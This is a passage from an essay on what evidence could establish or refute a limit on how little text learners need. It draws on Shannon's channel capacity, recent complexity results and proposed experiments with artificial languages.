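The lower bound has to cover every learner in the class, including those nobody has built. A scaling law can't do this, because it describes one training recipe. The proof should also state its assumptions. Many computational limits assume at least that P ≠ NP, which was still unproved on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. If an assumption turns out to be false, the limits that depend on it lose their proofs but may still be true. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational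 Complexity, 2026) makes this point about the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The algorithm that refuted the hypothesis gives no faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem, for instance.

A valid bound matters only if real tasks meet its assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed impossibility theorems related to AI and found that some were too specific to apply widely and others relied on unstated assumptions. They say one result, on the uncontrollability of AI, was proved without full rigour and only under degenerate conditions. Guerzhoy argues that whether learning from examples works is a fact about our universe, so anyone who claims it can't work needs evidence about our universe.

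Last, the conclusion has to be consistent with what people and machines already do. This requirement is the easiest to check, and Guerzhoy checked it using the example of labelled photographs.

### Shannon's limit on communication

Communication engineers have had a barrier that meets all six requirements since 1948. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how fast a noisy channel can carry messages with almost no errors. If the only disturbance is a steady random hiss, the limit is

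R < W × log₂(1 + S/N)

R is the rate in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry at most about 29,900 bits a second. This limit applies to every possible code, including those not yet invented.

The assumptions hold almost exactly in at least one important case, radio links with distant spacecraft. Costello and Forney (2006) note in *Channel Coding* that the only noise in these links arises in the receiver's front end, and it is the kind the theorem describes.

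Shannon also proved that a long code picked at random would very probably work at any rate below the limit. So engineers knew from the start how much they could still gain. But the proof did not give them a practical code, because a receiver that decodes a 1,000-bit message by brute force has to compare 2^1000 possibilities.

Finding practical codes took about half a century. For the first two decades most researchers worked on algebraic codes, which turned out not to be the way to reach the limit. Without any coding, a transmitter needs about 13 times the theoretical minimum power to limit errors to one bit in 100,000. NASA's standard code of the 1970s needed about 1.8 times the minimum for its rate and bandwidth. Turbo codes, introduced in the 1990s, and low-density parity-check codes brought this below 1.3. Robert Gallager had described the low-density codes and a way to decode them in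 his thesis around 1960, but they became popular only after turbo codes appeared.

Shannon's theorem showed that codes could improve on 1.8 but never get below 1, so an engineer in 1975 didn't have to guess the limit from slow progress. Nobody can calculate the corresponding limit for language, the smallest amount of text from which any learner could reach a given loss. Without it, we can't tell from q0's multiplier of 12.9 how much more improvement is possible.

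### Two old problems settled on one day

Without a theorem, people often judge whether a limit is real by how long others have failed to get past it. On 23 November 2026, answers to two old problems showed how unreliable this is.

One problem was to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. An algorithm has to read every link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. One method achieved this minimum rate of growth by making random choices. The best method without random choices was slower by a factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it would be at most about 4 for any network a computer could store.

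People tried for decades to remove that factor. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife spent about two years on the problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed the factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The main ideas came entirely from an AI model.

The other problem concerned two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the formulas differ only in their minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but since the late 1970s mathematicians had suspected that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications could produce the permanent. They write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of it.

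Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The best known method takes roughly 2^n operations, so the exact number needed is still unknown. Fortnow explains the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

This bound, too, covers only one class of methods, calculations made of additions and multiplications. Fortnow points out that ordinary computer programs could be much more powerful, so the bound does not settle whether P equals NP. It also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Where 1 + 1 = 0, as in the parity puzzle, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate.

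So decades of failure had preceded both a success and a proof of impossibility, and no one could have predicted from the failures alone which to expect. Other widely believed limits had fallen a month earlier. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists four conjectures that Gasarch had believed, each that a particular problem is hard. Results from October 2026 refuted three of them and proved the fourth. These four conjectures are not a fair sample of open problems, though. OpenAI's system, which proved the fourth, solved under 10 per cent of the problems that OpenAI gave it, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

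Failure to find a solution is stronger evidence that none exists when many separate efforts would all have had to miss it. A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems would solve them all and make P equal NP. Gasarch finds this connection more convincing evidence that P ≠ NP than the many failed attempts. By comparison, only about 15 to 20 problems are equivalent to 3SUM, one of the three problems that turned out to be easier than supposed. Research on learning from little text is even newer, and only a few groups have done most of it.

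### Evidence that falls short of proof

Weak evidence can justify a small change in confidence. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 per cent after VP ≠ VNP was proved. Experiments could shift opinions about sample efficiency in the same way, some of them by much more.

If ten times as many people and AI agents worked on contests with a fixed text, such as Slowrun, and the gains kept shrinking, that would suggest a limit nearby, especially if the entrants had tried new kinds of learner and not just larger ensembles. But progress can also slow when no limit is near. Multiplying two n × n tables takes about n^ω operations, and the lowest known value of ω fell only from 2.376 in 1990 to 2.371 in August 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*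 (2026). In October, OpenAI found a method that lowered it to 2.25, so the 36 years of slow progress were not due to a limit at 2.37.

If unrelated methods all stopped improving at the same loss, that would be another sign of a limit. Researchers could test whether that loss is the limit by averaging the methods' predictions. Suppose two methods each have an average loss of 1.39 over two tokens. One gives the first correct token a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, and the other method does the reverse. Averaging their probabilities gives 5/16 for both tokens, which is a loss of 1.16. The combined method used no extra data, so neither method alone had reached the limit.

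Methods that also agreed on individual tokens would be stronger evidence of a barrier, provided they had little else in common. A good comparison might include an ensemble of transformers, a program that builds explicit grammars and a network trained without gradient descent. An ensemble of three small models went below the limit of 3.43 that Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model. Someone who had tried only single models might have mistaken that limit for a floor.

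Artificial languages could provide the clearest evidence, because researchers can know both the irreducible loss and the best possible learner. Take a language of 100 words in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table of 100 rows describes it completely, and each row has 99 probabilities that can vary freely, which makes 9,900 unknown numbers. After a large number of words, n, the lowest loss that a learner without the table can generally expect is above the irreducible loss by about

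9,900/(2n)

With a million words, that is about 0.005. If a network trained on the same million words had a loss 0.02 above the irreducible loss, the best learner could have matched it with about 250,000 words, so the network's data efficiency could improve at most about fourfold.

The random walks that Barkeshli and colleagues studied are a simple case of this. A transformer trained on them improved more slowly than a program that only counted. Further experiments could add features of real language one at a time, such as nested clauses, distant references and arbitrary facts. But these experiments are limited because the best learner for an artificial language knows in advance what form the rules take, and nobody knows what form the rules of English take.

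| Experiment | Result that would favour a barrier | Result that would favour large headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Contests with a fixed text | Far more effort and new kinds of learner add little | A new kind of learner brings a large jump |
| Unrelated methods on one text | Their losses and individual predictions agree | Averaging their predictions lowers the loss a lot |
| Artificial languages | Networks stay close to the best learner as the languages become more realistic | Networks fall further behind the best learner |

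A large gap in the last experiment would show that the task itself isn't the obstacle. If every kind of network fell equally far behind, that would be some evidence of a limit on networks.

### Testing one claim

The claim that networks trained by gradient descent cannot reach adult language competence from 200 million words sounds precise, and many people would find it plausible.

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
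|---|---|---|
| Defined task and data | Undefined | The claim gives no test of competence and does not say which words |
| Defined class of learners | Partly met | It names gradient descent but not the architecture or starting parameters |
| Defined resource | Partly met | It limits words but not computation, repetition or pictures |
| Lower bound for the whole class | Unmet | No such proof exists |
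| Real language meets the assumptions | Unmet | No proof exists whose assumptions anyone could check |
| Consistent with people and existing systems | Met so far | Brains are probably outside the class, and no network has done it yet |

The claim does not define competence, and how well it holds up depends heavily on the definition. It is close to failing if competence means ordinary grammar, since GPT-BERT nearly matched individual people after training on 100 million words, though a larger model had written some of that text. The claim looks much safer if competence means turning statements into questions, because models trained on 50 million words did hardly better than chance at that task.

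The class is also much larger than it sounds. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner if someone designs the starting parameters for that purpose. Proving the claim as it stands would therefore mean proving a limit on every efficient learner given the same words. A more realistic claim would specify a standard transformer with random starting parameters, and would have to exclude pretrained ones because they bring in other data.

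Present results are far from settling the question. Two hundred million words are about 270 million tokens. If q0's multiplier of 12.9 held at that scale, q0 would learn as much from them as the nanochat baseline learns from about 3.4 billion tokens. In earlier work, models began to learn from examples in a prompt after training on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so this could be enough for at least one ability that small models lack. But if adult competence took as much text as Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the multiplier would have to be about 5,200, or 400 times the best so far. The multiplier needed depends on how adult competence is defined, and the claim doesn't define it.

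The claim would remain unproven however many networks failed, and a single success would refute it. People who believe it could instead forecast that by a stated year, no standard transformer trained on a specified collection of 200 million words will match adults on a specified set of tests. Even if the forecast came true, it would not establish a barrier, because nobody may have found the right method yet.

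### What optimists have to show

The prediction that machines will learn from a thousandth of today's text also needs evidence. The lack of a proven barrier is not enough, because lower bounds are hard to prove even when they are true. When OpenAI's method for multiplying tables appeared in October 2026, nobody had ruled out an exponent below 2.25. Less than two months later, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n-by-n tables using only the four arithmetic operations takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that someone might prove such a bound.

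Disproving a supposed barrier can also allow only a very small improvement. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and people believed that the time required for a list of n numbers had to grow essentially as n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Williams, 2026) describes a method whose time grows as n^1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the time, even if each step takes as long as before. Likewise, showing that current learners are not the best possible would not by itself show that a much better one exists.

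The measured multipliers are stronger evidence, but only near the scale of the experiments. DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 330,000 times as much text as q0. Predicting the size of q0's saving at 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, then training the models, would test whether it carries over to larger scales. The human example doesn't show that it would, because people also have bodies and an inherited inductive bias.

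A far better method might also need too much computation to be practical. Shannon's random codes were too slow to decode, and a learner that needed 99.9 per cent less text but a million times the computation would be impractical for most purposes. An optimist should therefore state how much computation the method may use, as well as how much data.

Finding the method could also take a lot of work. Coding researchers knew how much they could gain and still needed about 50 years. AI systems now search for mathematical proofs much faster than people did, but they can use a proof checker to test whether a finished proof is correct. No such checker exists for a new training recipe, so somebody has to train models with it at several scales and compare them with a well-tuned baseline.
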